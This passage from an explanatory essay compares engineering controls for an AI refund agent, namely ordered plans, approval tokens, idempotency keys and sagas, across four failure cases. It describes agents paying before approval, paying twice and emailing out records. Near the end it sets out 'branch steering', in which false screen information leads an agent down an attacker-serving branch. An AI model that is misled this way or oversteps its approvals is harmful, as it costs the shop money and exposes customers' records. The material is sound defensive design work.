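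Rejecting used tokens would also prevent the double payment, but the engine's second request would be refused, and the shop might tell the customer that her refund has failed when the money is already in her account. With the key, the engine instead receives confirmation that the refund went through.

The fault in case C is in the engine's retry rule, but this repair is mostly in the payment tool. The shop could instead turn off the engine's automatic retries for payments, but then somebody would have to look into every lost reply. The key also covers other causes, such as a model repeating the call or a clerk clicking twice, provided both requests carry it. Case C is correctly labelled an orchestration failure, but a team that worked only on the orchestrator because of that label would miss the better repair.

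### Undoing what has been done

Some runs fail halfway, with several steps complete and the rest impossible. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed *sagas* for this problem in 1987, when they were working on database transactions too long to run as a single unit. The developer splits the work into steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ and gives each step a compensating step *C* that undoes its effect. The system then aims for one of two outcomes:

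*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

*T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁

If the system can't complete every step, it reverses the effects of the completed ones, starting with the most recent. For example, an AI agent that has booked a flight but can't find a hotel would cancel the flight.

The shop can't undo every step of the refund. Looking up an order needs no compensation, and the shop can withdraw an approval. But it can't reliably take back a payment, because the customer may have spent the money or may dispute the charge. It can't unsend an email either, only send a correction. The payment should therefore come after every step that might fail for a good reason, such as the eligibility check. Once the shop has paid, it should retry the notification until it succeeds rather than try to reverse the payment. Microsoft similarly advises requiring stricter approval for actions that are harder to reverse.

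Sagas also help with missing steps, because the system running one keeps a lasting record of which steps have finished. When the seller's stop word ends the refund after the look-up, the record shows one step complete and four to go. A program that searches for unfinished refunds every hour would find this one, and could restart it or pass it to a member of staff. The customer would still get her money, though late. The compensating steps belong in program code as well, because a model that improvises its own clean-up after a failure can do further damage.

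### The four refunds under each control

| Control | A: pays $8,000 | B: pays before approval | C: engine pays $80 twice | D: emails out records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on the order of the model's calls | No | Stops it | No, the engine's retry bypasses the rules | Only if the rules exclude the extra steps |
| Ordered plan, fixed beforehand | No | Stops it | No, if the engine retries a planned step | Stops the added steps |
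| Approval token | No | Stops it | Only if the token works once | No |
| Idempotency key | No | No | Stops it | No |
| Saga | No | No, but can try to recover the money | No, but can try to recover the second $80 | No, nobody can recall the records |

None of these controls stops case A, because its five steps ran in the right order. A token that stated the approved amount would stop it if the payment tool compared that amount with the one in the call, but that check only limits the arguments of one call, so the shop still needs its price check.

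According to the table, a fixed order of steps, a token, a key and the price check together cover cases A to C and the added steps in case D. This combination takes fairly little work to build, since the last three are small pieces of ordinary code around the payment tool. A shop that can't yet replace a free-running agent with a workflow engine could add those three first.

### When the permitted path is the wrong one

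All of these controls depend on somebody having written the right order. If the shop's graph omits the approval step, the engine will consistently pay unapproved refunds. Translating a manual into rules automatically doesn't remove this risk. Anand and colleagues say that agreement between their rules and their test traces is some evidence, but not proof, that the rules match the manual. Compliance fell when they used weaker models for the translation. Mistakes in the test can also hide mistakes in the rules. Anand and colleagues left one benchmark out of their main results because its scoring ignored the arguments of tool calls and so accepted some incorrect runs.

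The language a plan is written in can also make it hard to analyse before it runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that even restricted Python has this problem, for example because an error can divert the program to a different branch. It suggests a purpose-built language with simple conditions and a limit on every loop. A refund plan would need only five lines in such a language.

An agent that operates a computer through its screen can't know beforehand which window or button it will meet, so a fixed plan has to provide for many possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the fixed-plan approach to such agents. Its plans needed about ten times as many tool calls and branches as plans for AgentDojo, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that went unused in any given run. This approach keeps the attacker's text out of the plan, but the developer has a much larger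 plan to check.

More branches also give an attacker more to choose from. The same paper describes *branch steering*, in which false information on the screen leads the agent down a path that is in the plan but serves the attacker. For example, the refund plan might have a branch for goods that arrived broken, which doesn't wait for the customer to return them. A dishonest customer only has to convince the model that her lamp arrived broken, and every call that follows is in the plan and in the right order. The shop therefore has to protect the decision at the branch, perhaps by getting the damage report from the delivery company or by having a person look at photographs of expensive items.
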